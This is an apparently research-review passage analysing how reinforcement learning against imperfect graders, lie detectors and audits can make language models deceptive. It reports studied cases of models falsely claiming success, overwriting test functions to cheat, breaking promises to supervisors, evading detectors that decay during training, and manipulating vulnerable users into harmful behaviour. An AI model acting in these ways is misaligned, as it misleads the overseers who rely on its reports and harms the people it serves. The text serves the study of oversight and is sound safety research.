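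Under the Bradley–Terry model, these values mean that a missed lie beats the true answer in 73% of comparisons and a caught lie does so in 12%. (The paper reports 5% for caught lies, but its formula gives 12%.) Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the resulting preferences, then trained Llama-3.1-8B against it with GRPO. For comparison, they also used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from the stored pairs of answers without having the model write new ones.

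The table gives results for three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts. Before this training, the model lied in about 22% of its answers.

| Training method | Detector's hit rate | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across all GRPO runs, models lied in less than 25% of answers when the detector's hit rate was above 80%, and in more than 85% when it was between 60% and 70%, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception*. Since the original model already lied 22% of the time, a rate just under 25% shows only that training did little harm. Some policies kept lying, but the detector no longer flagged them.

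The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the detector's hit rate was about 68%, raising the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0 to 0.5 cut the deception rate from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. At a hit rate of about 91%, the coefficient made much less difference. This fits the two-output model. For a kind of lie that the detector always misses, the reward gap is 1, so the odds of lying can grow by a factor of e^(1/β) under the penalty. That factor is about 22,000 at the study's default β of 0.1, but only 7.4 at 0.5.

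DPO models lied about half as often as GRPO models on average, and the KL coefficient barely affected them. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO scores several new answers to each question, so the model gets direct feedback on which lies earn a high reward. A DPO model sees only one stored pair of answers per question. The DPO models' deception rate stayed fairly close to the rate at which the simulated labellers preferred lies, as if the models had learned how often the labellers preferred lies but not which ones.

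### Why one third was not enough

In this experiment the reward is 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for honesty and −1 for a detected lie, so lying and honesty break even at a detection probability of (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or one third. The GRPO policies switched from deceptive to honest at about twice that probability. Cundy and Gleave put the switch at around 60%, 70% and 75% in different parts of the paper.

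Group normalisation explains some of the gap. With groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation raises the break-even point to about 39% when half the answers are lies and to 50% when only one is a lie. The rest can't be explained by the reward model failing to distinguish caught lies from missed ones, because if it gave all lies the same score, that score would fall below the score for the truth at a hit rate of 38%.

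A better explanation is that the detector's hit rate is measured on the lies in the dataset, while the reward gap depends on the lies the policy writes. A detector that catches 65% of the dataset's lies may catch very few lies of another kind, and GRPO reinforces whichever kind gets more reward. The formula still holds if *d* is the detector's current hit rate on the policy's own lies, but nobody knows that rate before training.

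A second experiment supports this explanation. Cundy and Gleave replaced the reward model with one trained directly on the values 2, 1 and −1, which made it better at distinguishing lies the graders missed from lies they caught. Policies then became honest only at hit rates above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model.

### Larger models and false alarms

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment using Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. A given KL coefficient restrains some models more than others, so they adjusted the coefficient during training to keep every policy about equally far from its starting point.

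At a hit rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The decline is encouraging, but both figures are far above 1%, the most that would have been possible if the detector had continued to catch 99% of lies. GPT-4o decided which answers were lies, and in the 2025 study it disagreed with human labels 9% of the time, so its mistakes may explain some of the excess, but they would not account for 34%.

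False alarms were rare as long as the detector's training data resembled the answers it had to judge. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on other datasets and set them to catch 90% of lies, the policies were no more deceptive, but the detectors flagged many more honest answers:

| Detector's training data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other datasets | 3.7–14% | 43–67% |

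In reinforcement learning, the grader scores text the model has just written, so the most relevant mismatch is between that text and text from other models. A detector trained on other models' answers, when set to catch a high share of deceptive answers, flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's honest ones.

If an expert reviews every flagged answer, false alarms cost money but don't distort the reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a cheaper version that gives every flagged answer −1 without review. It worked about as well when false alarms were rare. With a false-alarm rate of 67%, however, an honest answer would earn −0.34 on average and a lie −0.70, so an evasive answer that scored 0 and escaped the detector would beat both.

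The dataset is also artificial, because anyone who reads the whole conversation can spot the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor reading the text would do better than their detector here. A detector that reads internal activity would be more useful where the text alone doesn't reveal the lie, but neither study tested such cases.

### Penalising or discarding

A trainer can penalise a flagged output or leave it out of the update. Leaving it out removes the only training pressure against deception, although it looks safer because a false alarm then wastes only one training example.

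Suppose that two of eight reports on the failed database fix falsely claim success and the other six admit failure. The grader gives an accepted claim 1 and an admission 0.2, and it catches one of the two false claims. If the caught claim scores −1, the average score is 0.15, so the missed claim has an advantage of +0.85 and the caught claim −1.15. Together they lower the probability of claiming success. If the trainer discards the caught claim instead, the average of the remaining scores is 0.31. The missed claim then has an advantage of +0.69 and each admission −0.11, so false claims become more likely.

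Training still pushes towards deception at any hit rate below 100%, because the deceptive outputs that survive the filter have fooled the grader and always earn the full reward. While deception is rare, a detector that catches 90% of it slows its growth about tenfold, which could be enough if honest outputs soon start to earn more. Even a perfect detector would only reduce the push towards deception to zero.

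In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two approaches in practice. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, giving 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that runs. The model could cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests, which is deceptive because the grader then records a pass for code it never tested. Without a detector, the model ended up cheating in all ten runs.

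Discarding had mixed results when Wong and colleagues tried it with two detectors, a probe (a classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a language-model judge. With the probe, discarding stopped one form of adaptation to the detector, but the model still cheated in some runs. With the judge, discarding worked no better than a penalty.

When the penalty was half the reward for passing the tests, the model still learned to cheat. Raising the penalty to twice that reward and scaling it with the probe's score suppressed cheating more effectively, but in 40% of those runs the model ended up giving only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues recommend discarding for probes, but not for judges.

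They then combined several improvements on two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions in which patients suggested a diagnosis, and the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. Combining discarding, a lower threshold for flagging and easier questions cut wrongful agreement by 22.4 points and lowered performance by 1.2 points. In the other, the model wrote biographies and was rewarded for including many facts, even if some were false. A similar combination reduced fabrication by only 9 points, and discarding made it slightly worse. On this task, the probe caught 68% of bad outputs in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as fabrication spread.

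### Accuracy before and after training

For the programming task, Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by reversing a random share of the correct labels. The model can't learn to avoid these errors, so the break-even formula should apply fairly well.

If the penalty equals the reward for passing the tests and the detector is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time at the point when cheating usually starts to rise quickly, so it earns 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.25, where the 0.3 is the average penalty for false accusations. Honest attempts therefore earn more than cheating at 90% accuracy. At 70%, cheating earns 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. The two are equal at 82.5%, but that figure is approximate because the runs used group normalisation.

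The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real detectors that were equally or more accurate before training. The real judge initially caught 67% of cheating and falsely flagged 3.5% of honest attempts, so cheating would have earned about as much as honesty (1.48 versus 1.45). But in the first three runs its accuracy fell by 43% during training, and most runs that used a real detector ended in cheating.

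Testing detectors before training didn't show which would remain reliable during it. Two judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, had almost identical accuracy, hit rates and false-alarm rates on a prepared test set. With the loophole closed, models trained against Qwen3 235B later solved 12.7% of problems, while those trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4%. A second judge may not reveal the problem either, because in the three runs where Qwen3 235B lost accuracy, judges not used in training also lost 30–34%.

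Penalties worked better in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), where applying them through the reward kept cheating near zero in all three runs, even with a simple probe. Most penalties applied directly in the training loss eventually failed. By step 720, the detectors in the direct-penalty runs no longer flagged a supplied set of cheating responses at their original thresholds. This happened even in runs where the model rarely cheated, so a low rate of cheating doesn't guarantee that the detector still works.

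### What the training record can't reveal

When a detector decays unnoticed, studying the training data more closely isn't guaranteed to reveal its errors without outside information about which outputs are right. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They consider a grader that accepts every right output and also some wrong ones.

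The proof compares two possible worlds in which the grader gives the same scores. All the outputs it accepts are right in one world, but some are wrong in the other. If training starts from the same model and makes the same random choices in both, the first batch of outputs is identical, and so are the scores and the update. The second batch then comes from the same updated model, and so on to the end of training. The complete record of prompts, outputs, scores, probabilities and gradients is therefore the same in both worlds.

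Any method that looks for errors using only this record will give the same answer in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one of them. In the database example, a thousand accepted reports that the fix works look the same in the record whether or not the databases work.

Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong doesn't solve the problem, because the record doesn't show which ones. Moya and colleagues extend the argument to training by considering two worlds, where the accepted outputs that are right in one are wrong in the other, and vice versa. An update that makes wrong outputs rarer in the first world makes right outputs rarer in the second. So no rule based only on the record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking right answers.

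The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every possible world, but trainers usually know something about the world they are in. A person who knows that overwriting a test function is cheating can spot the cheating by reading the code. A lie detector trained on true labels also adds outside information, though that information may become less useful as the model changes.

### Correcting the update with audits

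An audit shows whether an accepted output is right. The simplest correction estimates which change to the model's parameters would make accepted errors more likely, then makes the opposite change. But all of a model's outputs depend on the same parameters, so this can also make right answers less likely.

Moya and colleagues reduce this side effect by removing part of the correction. Let **a** be the direction in parameter space that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and **e** the direction that raises the rate of accepted errors fastest. The correction is

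−λ × [**e** − (**a**·**e** / **a**·**a**) **a**]

where λ sets its strength and the dots denote dot products. Subtracting the second term removes the part of **e** that points along **a**, so a small correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Every accepted output is either right or an error. If the correction lowers the rate of errors without changing the total, it must raise the rate of right answers by the same amount.

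The trainer doesn't have to audit everything. If each accepted output has a probability ρ of being audited, dividing the weight of each error found by ρ gives the right update direction on average. With one audit in four, each error found counts four times. In the version without the subtraction, this is equivalent to penalizing an accepted error by λ/ρ when an audit finds it. An error that scores 1 then receives an average reward of 1 − λ, however rare the audits are. This is the trade-off between detection and penalty size again, and rare audits with large weights again make the updates noisier.

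Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to produce a 12-digit answer by replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint always earned the reward. Copying is a shortcut rather than deception, since the grader is right about the digits it checks, but an audit deals with a deceptive output in the same way.

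The model first learned a mixture of solving the task, copying the hint and giving answers that the grader rejects. It then trained for 20 rounds of 16 outputs each. The table shows results on new prompts, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accepted | Right | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO, no audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
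| All accepted outputs audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| A quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The acceptance rate, the metric a trainer would normally see, is almost the same in the last four rows. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for auditing all of them.

The subtraction helped less than the theory might suggest, and in this task the true labels mattered much more than the geometry. With full auditing, the simple correction ended at 98.4% right answers, slightly above the 97.2% in the table. The more elaborate version improved faster, with 85.0% right after five rounds against 65.6%.

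Several features of the test made it easy for audits to work. The audits were never wrong, and the model could already solve the task some of the time. Moya and colleagues also scaled each correction to be at least as large as GRPO's own step, so a few labels could have a large effect. Accepted errors were also common from the start. If only 1% of the 320 outputs in a run had been accepted errors, auditing a quarter of accepted outputs would have found fewer than one error on average.

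### Alternating with a correct grader

A trainer can occasionally grade a whole batch correctly instead of auditing individual outputs. Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic experiments by replacing the faulty grader with a ground-truth grader at regular intervals.

Using the correct grader on one step in ten mostly fixed the runs that had plateaued, so their progress was delayed rather than stopped. For the "python" trigger, which had made accuracy collapse, the same change slowed the collapse only slightly. Preventing it took the correct grader on every second step.

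In most cases the model kept the triggers and learned to combine them with correct working, as when it wrote "Certainly" and then solved the sum. The faulty grader then accepted every output, so all further learning came from the steps with the correct grader, and even a few of these raised accuracy. There was no break-even point, because the trigger and the right answer could appear in the same output.

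The break-even formula is more relevant to the outputs with "python" because they were nearly always wrong. With a correct grader on one step in ten, these outputs received an average reward of about 0.9, so ordinary answers would have had to be more than 90% accurate to compete. Qwen3-1.7B reached only 85.6% accuracy even with perfect grading on every step. With a correct grader on every second step, the "python" outputs received about 0.5, as they did when the trigger fired half the time, and ordinary answers could plausibly overtake them before the trigger spread.

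A report cannot honestly claim that a failed fix works, so a false claim of success is closer to "python" than to "Certainly". The success with one correct step in ten may therefore poorly predict how many audits are needed to prevent deception.

### Random checks or a detector

A trainer with a limited number of expert labels can use them to check random outputs or use a detector to choose which outputs to check. Cundy and Gleave compared the two methods for 120,000 answers, including the labels needed to train the detector in the second method's total.

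When half the answers are lies, a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers uses 54,600 expert labels. The same number of labels spread at random would cover 45.5% of all answers and about the same share of the lies. Honesty earns more reward than lying when more than a third of lies are caught, so either method would favor honesty.

The detector has the advantage when lies are rarer and it needs few examples. If a tenth of the answers are lies and 300 examples are enough to train it, it uses 18,000 labels and catches 80% of lies. Random checks using the same number of labels would catch 15%, too few to make honesty more rewarding than lying. (The average rewards that Cundy and Gleave print for random checks don't follow from their formula, but correcting them doesn't change which method does better.) Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 would lower the break-even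 catch rate to about 14% and make random checks sufficient, at least without group normalisation.

This comparison assumes that the model doesn't adapt to the detector, but random checks work even if it does. If the expert can recognise every kind of lie, checking a random 15% of answers catches about 15% of each kind, whatever the model learns to write. Random checks of unflagged answers would also show how many lies the detector currently misses, which neither the training record nor a test before training can do.

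## How often exploitable episodes occur

An episode is exploitable if deception would score higher than the best honest output available to the model. For example, a trainer might restart the server to check the model's work on some database tasks but not others. A false claim of success then scores lower than an honest admission of failure on the checked tasks, but higher on the unchecked ones. Making exploitable episodes rarer can stop deception from growing or only slow it down, depending on whether the model can tell them apart from the others.

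### One habit for every episode

Suppose deception earns *g* more than honesty in a fraction *f* of episodes and *c* less in the rest. A model that can't tell which kind of episode it is in has to deceive at the same rate in both, so only the average reward gap matters:

D = f × g − (1 − f) × c

Deception grows when D is positive, which means when

f > c / (g + c)

For example, a false claim of success might earn 0.6 on average when nobody restarts the server and −0.3 when somebody does, while an admission earns 0.2 either way. Then *g* is 0.4, *c* is 0.5 and the threshold is about 0.56. Deception dies out if the trainer checks more than 44% of the tasks.

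This is the break-even formula for detection in another form, because random checks catch a share 1 − f of the false claims. If a heavier penalty raised *c* to 5, deception would still decline with 90% of tasks unchecked.

Under GRPO, however, dividing by the standard deviation again cancels the penalty's size in some cases. This happens when the trainer checks either all the reports on a task or none of them, and all the admissions in a group get the same score. Each group then pushes equally hard, either toward deception or away from it, so the threshold is close to one half. With *c* set to 5 and 10% of tasks checked, training would suppress deception without the division but teach it with the division.

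Checking scattered reports can work better than checking whole groups when the penalty is heavy. With a penalty of 9 and four deceptive reports in eight, the break-even point was 27% for scattered checks and 50% for whole-group checks.

### A separate habit for each kind

Now suppose the prompt reveals whether the grader will check. Perhaps some tasks come with a test server and others don't. The model can then learn one rate of deception for exploitable episodes, p_e, and another for ordinary ones, p_o. The two-output law applies to each separately:

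dp_e/dt = η × f × [p_e(1 − p_e)]² × g

dp_o/dt = −η × (1 − f) × [p_o(1 − p_o)]² × c

In the first equation, *f* affects only how fast deception grows. Deception approaches 100% of exploitable episodes whether they make up 50% or 2% of training, though 25 times more slowly at 2%. The penalty *c* doesn't appear in that equation, so no punishment in ordinary episodes can prevent deception in exploitable episodes.

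With *f* at 2% and *g* at 0.4, going from complete honesty to constant deception in exploitable episodes raises the average reward by only 0.008, which a trainer looking at averages could easily miss.

Most cues are less reliable than a missing test server, so the threshold applies to the share of episodes with a given cue that are exploitable. If 2% of all episodes are exploitable, and a certain phrase appears in 90% of those and 1% of the others, then about 65% of the episodes with the phrase are exploitable. That is above the 56% threshold, so the model learns to deceive when it sees the phrase. If the phrase appears in 5% of the other episodes, the share falls to 27% and deception earns less reward on average than honesty. With these rewards and 2% of episodes exploitable, a cue has to be about 61 times as common in exploitable episodes as in others for the model to learn to deceive when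 it sees it.

### Targeting 2% of users

Williams and colleagues, who trained the assistant that lied about failed bookings, also tested whether a model would learn to exploit a small minority of users. Simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a problem, such as gambling, smoking or theft, and said they wanted to carry on. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the behavior, while the other users preferred sound advice.

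Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares of vulnerable users. In one conversation, a trained model told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that selling the pharmacy's medicines would be borrowing against future winnings, not stealing. That reply is deceptive because it earns its rating by convincing the user of something false. Other harmful replies may only have endorsed what a user already wanted to do.

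In this experiment, each user's profile gave the model a very strong cue about which replies would earn a high rating. The profile listed character traits and was presented as the chatbot's memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the profiles, with instructions to make the vulnerable users sound gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others sound independent.

Williams and colleagues worried about this and tried other cues, this time with half the users vulnerable. In one version the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and it learned faster than with the gullible profiles, possibly because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful, so it tries fewer harmful replies. When the only cues were subtle ones in the user's message, the model struggled to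 tell users apart in a single exchange but managed it in two.

In the hardest version, vulnerable and ordinary users opened with identical messages and had no distinguishing profile, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. This behaviour earned more reward overall when half the users were vulnerable. If only 2% were, it would harm about 13 ordinary users for every vulnerable one, and most of those ordinary users would give it bad ratings. Williams and colleagues also expect the 75% and 20% rates to change with the share of vulnerable users. The 2% result therefore depends on a clear cue, and it doesn't show that a model could identify such a small minority through conversation alone.

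The training method probably also helped the model learn to target vulnerable users. Each round used the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples. If harmful replies to vulnerable users got the highest ratings, those users could supply nearly a third of the examples despite being only 2% of all users. GRPO compares outputs only with others for the same prompt, so vulnerable users would account for about 2% of the groups, and the model would probably learn to target them more slowly.

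When Williams and colleagues mixed in two general safety datasets, up to 75% of the total, harmful replies in the therapy task hardly declined. The separate equations predict this if the model can tell the added conversations from the therapy ones, because the added conversations lower *f* without changing the reward for deceiving a vulnerable user. The added data improved scores on safety benchmarks, but those benchmarks were already a poor guide to this kind of harm. A model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

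As in the booking task, a language model played the users and rated the replies. The experiment therefore shows that training can find and exploit a minority that rates this way, but it does not show that 2% of real users do or that their profiles would identify them. Williams and colleagues claim only that training can do this, and they argue that such ratings are plausible for some minorities.

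They also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will grade it. It can't single out a gullible annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. Under the mixture threshold, a trick that fools 2% of annotators and annoys the rest will die out. The same trick could survive among users whose profiles the model can read.

### When a rare exception gets lost

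The separate equations assume that training in ordinary episodes doesn't affect how the model behaves in exploitable ones. In a real model, the same parameters determine behavior in both, so learning to be honest in one kind of episode will usually make the model somewhat more honest in the other.

Let κ be the share of an update's effect that carries over, from 0 for fully separate habits to 1 for a single habit. If deception starts at the same rate everywhere, it initially grows in exploitable episodes only when

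f × g > κ × (1 − f) × c

With *f* at 2% and the same *g* and *c* as before, κ must be below about 1.6%, which is a strict requirement. With a larger κ, deception in exploitable episodes can still increase later. If half of each update carries over and deception starts at 5%, its rate in exploitable episodes first falls to about 0.5%. The rate then starts to climb again because deception in ordinary episodes has become so rare that training has almost nothing left to punish there. This can happen only if the model still occasionally produces a deceptive output for the grader to reward.

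*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to open chests. A familiar key usually worked, but when it failed, the agent could do better by switching to another tool. If switching succeeded often enough in training, reinforcement learning taught the agent to switch when that was worthwhile and closed 74% to 95% of the gap to the best possible reward on new problems. If successful switches were rare, training strengthened the agent's habit of using the key and made it perform worse than an untrained agent.

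Deceiving only when the grader won't check is also an exception to a habit, so a model could lose that exception in the same way. How common the exception must be to survive will depend on the model and the cue. In the therapy experiment, the model still learned an exception that applied 2% of the time.

### Errors that many prompts share

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this carry-over in a model small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, learned to multiply single digits. There were 64 problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and 100 possible two-digit answers.

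For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer, so the false-positive rate over all possible wrong answers was 1 in 99 in every condition. The conditions differed only in how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. At one extreme, the grader accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, and at the other, it accepted the same one for all 64.

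Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44.1% of the time, and 12.8% of the answers that would have earned reward were wrong. After 400 training steps at the learning rate a trainer would normally have picked, that share had fallen to 2.5% when the grader accepted a different error on each problem, and true accuracy was 97.4%. When the grader accepted the same error on every problem, the share averaged 16.0% and true accuracy was 84.0%.

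The reason lies in the baseline. Let V be the share of the model's answers that the grader accepts. On a problem that accepts the wrong answer, that answer scores 1 and has an advantage of 1 − V. On a problem that rejects it, it scores 0 and has an advantage of −V. Suppose a fraction *u* of problems accept it, the model writes it equally often on all of them, and an update on one problem affects the others equally. The average push on the wrong answer is then proportional to

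u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

This is the same mixture threshold, with *g* = 1 − V and *c* = V. Training makes a wrong answer less likely through the problems where the grader rejects it, so an answer accepted on only a few problems is suppressed by the rest, and one accepted on every problem is not suppressed at all. The formula doesn't include the false-positive rate. Because V rises as the model improves, an error can spread early in training and decline later.

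To confirm that shared parameters cause the effect, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the transformer. The outcome no longer depended on how many problems shared the error. Even when the grader accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the copies ended with 95.9% accuracy, and wrong answers became a smaller share of rewarded answers.

Whether a shared error spreads depends heavily on the learning rate. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of rewarded answers that were wrong, averaged over ten runs with the Adam optimiser.

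| Learning rate | Error accepted on one problem | Error accepted on all problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |

Widely accepted errors always did better than narrowly accepted ones, and this also held with GRPO and plain gradient descent, except where training broke down. Whether an error grew or declined was less consistent. At the lowest rate even the universal error declined, and at the highest even the narrow one grew. The +2.8 in the second row is weak evidence of growth, because the final share of wrong answers among rewarded ones ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median below the starting level. But at a rate of 0.003, the universal error spread in all ten runs, while the narrow one declined in all ten. With GRPO, errors spread when more than about 27% of problems accepted them.

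That 27% is well below V, which began at about 47.5%, so the simple formula gives the wrong point for the switch. One reason is that the starting model wrote each accepted error more often on the problems where the grader accepted it, about 3.3% of the time compared with 0.5% elsewhere. Training therefore had few chances to discourage the error on the problems where the grader rejected it. When Li and colleagues started from a model that wrote the same error about equally often on all problems, training at the normal learning rate suppressed it unless the grader accepted it on every problem.

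Li and colleagues compared two ways of repairing a grader. Both removed the same number of accepted errors, so an audit that only counted errors would have rated them equally. One eliminated a single error shared by all the problems, and the other eliminated 64 separate ones. Removing the shared error gave 8 points higher accuracy at the usual learning rate and 38 points higher at the next one up.

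A KL penalty can lower accuracy when errors are narrow, because it keeps the mix of accepted answers near its starting proportions and so preserves errors that training would otherwise remove. With a coefficient of 0.3, accuracy in the narrow condition fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

In a language model, a shared error would usually be a general behavior, such as writing "all tests pass" whatever the task, rather than one identical string. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in how widely errors are shared could explain why studies of faulty program tests disagree. Each leaky test in Zhang's experiment worked for only one problem, whereas Wong and colleagues' model learned to overwrite the test function, which works on any problem. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how widely those errors were shared, and the studies differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues also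 planted the errors in their starting model, so their experiment doesn't show how a model would discover a shared error for itself.

### Deception that pays on many tasks

Developers train large models on many kinds of tasks, and most tricks work only on some of them. A forged return label fools the grader of an email task but is useless on a mathematics problem. Falsely claiming success can work on almost any task where the grader relies on the model's report.

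A trait spreads when it is more common in higher-scoring outputs, even if the reward never targets it. This also held when Soubki and colleagues simulated GRPO on a small table of probabilities instead of a neural network. By the same rule, a habit of false reporting would spread if it went with higher scores across the whole mixture of tasks, even if it lowered reward on some of them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

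A trick is learned more slowly when it earns reward in fewer episodes. Suppose a run has 10,000 prompts. If they all come from one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task has 10,000 chances to earn reward. If they are split equally among 100 kinds of task, the same trick has only 100 chances, but a strategy that works on all of them still has 10,000. Variety therefore slows the learning of each narrow trick a hundredfold without slowing the general strategy. This suggests that varied training protects well against deception that depends on one grader's quirks, but poorly against deception that would fool most graders.

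*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model of when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In that model, greater variety can make up for a lower starting probability. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires the variety to grow by a roughly constant factor. The model's assumptions may not hold for large language models.

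### Learning to side with the grader

The most general strategy of this kind is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Calling a model reward-seeking is therefore a claim about what happens inside it, which deception defined by its effect does not require.

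Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that wants honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. They used documents because putting the preferences in the prompt, though simpler, might have made the model suspect a test.

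In one test, a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
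|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did when it believed the grader wanted completion, so that belief didn't make it less honest. It became much more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, but this is reassuring only where the model expects a grader to reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a similar pattern in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

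Højmark and colleagues also used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints more often followed the grader's preference over that of users or leadership. When the invented documents instead gave users and leadership conflicting preferences, the results changed comparatively little during training. Better absorption of the documents would have affected both comparisons, so it doesn't fully explain the late checkpoint's shift toward the grader.

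Redwood Research trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. That version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original, which supports the method.

It isn't clear how general the o3 result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. The two training runs differ in many ways, so we can't tell which difference explains the discrepancy. The o3 study also doesn't test the prediction about variety, because it compares stages of a single run without varying the mixture of tasks.

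If a model does learn this strategy, the mixture threshold gives little protection. A model that always deceives loses *c* in every ordinary episode, so it needs *f* above 56% in the first example. A model that deceives only when it correctly expects deception to raise its reward gains *g* in exploitable episodes and loses nothing in the others. Its threshold is therefore 0, and any positive share of exploitable episodes gives it a higher average reward than honesty. The model could also use the strategy on a new kind of task where it believes deception will raise its reward, even if training never rewarded deception on that task.

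Real models sometimes misjudge what a grader rewards, and each deception that the grader punishes trains them somewhat against the strategy. But further training also tends to correct the misjudgements. As Højmark and colleagues argue, adding more tasks on which the grader rewards honesty may therefore fail to remove reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model will be honest on those tasks and score as well as an honest one. Even repairing every exploitable grader would only reduce the reward gap between the two models to zero. Training would then stop favouring the reward-seeking model, but the scores would not push it to be honest for reasons other than reward.

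## How a rare rewarded deception becomes common

Suppose the database assistant falsely claims success in 1% of its reports on failed fixes. The grader accepts every false claim and gives it a reward of 1, while admissions of failure get 0. The reward gap D is therefore 1, and the two-output law predicts that false claims will spread. How long this takes depends mostly on how rare the false claims are at the start.

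### How long the spread takes

With a learning rate of 1 and no group normalisation, the law becomes

dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²

The time needed to rise from a starting rate p₀ to 50% is the integral of 1/[p(1 − p)]² between those two values:

T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln[(1 − p₀)/p₀]

Starting from 1%, the three terms are 100, −1.0 and 9.2, for a total of about 108 time units. Starting from 0.1%, they are 1,000, −1.0 and 13.8, for a total of about 1,013. The first term is by far the largest, so a deception that starts ten times rarer takes nearly ten times as long to spread. A time unit is roughly one update at this learning rate. Real learning rates differ, so the comparisons are more informative than the totals.

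For most of this time, a trainer would see very few false claims. Their share takes 51 units to double from 1% to 2%, almost half the total. It reaches 10% after 95 units and then rises to 90% in only 27 more. On a graph this would look like a sudden change in the model, although the reward gap was the same throughout.

Group normalisation divides the push by the standard deviation of the scores, σ. When every false claim scores 1 and every admission 0, σ is √[p(1 − p)] in a large group, so

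dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

T = 2(1 − 2p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀)]

Rad and colleagues solve the same equation for wrong answers that die out under a perfect grader. Here it gives about 20 time units from a starting share of 1% and 63 from 0.1%, so a share ten times smaller takes only about three times as long.

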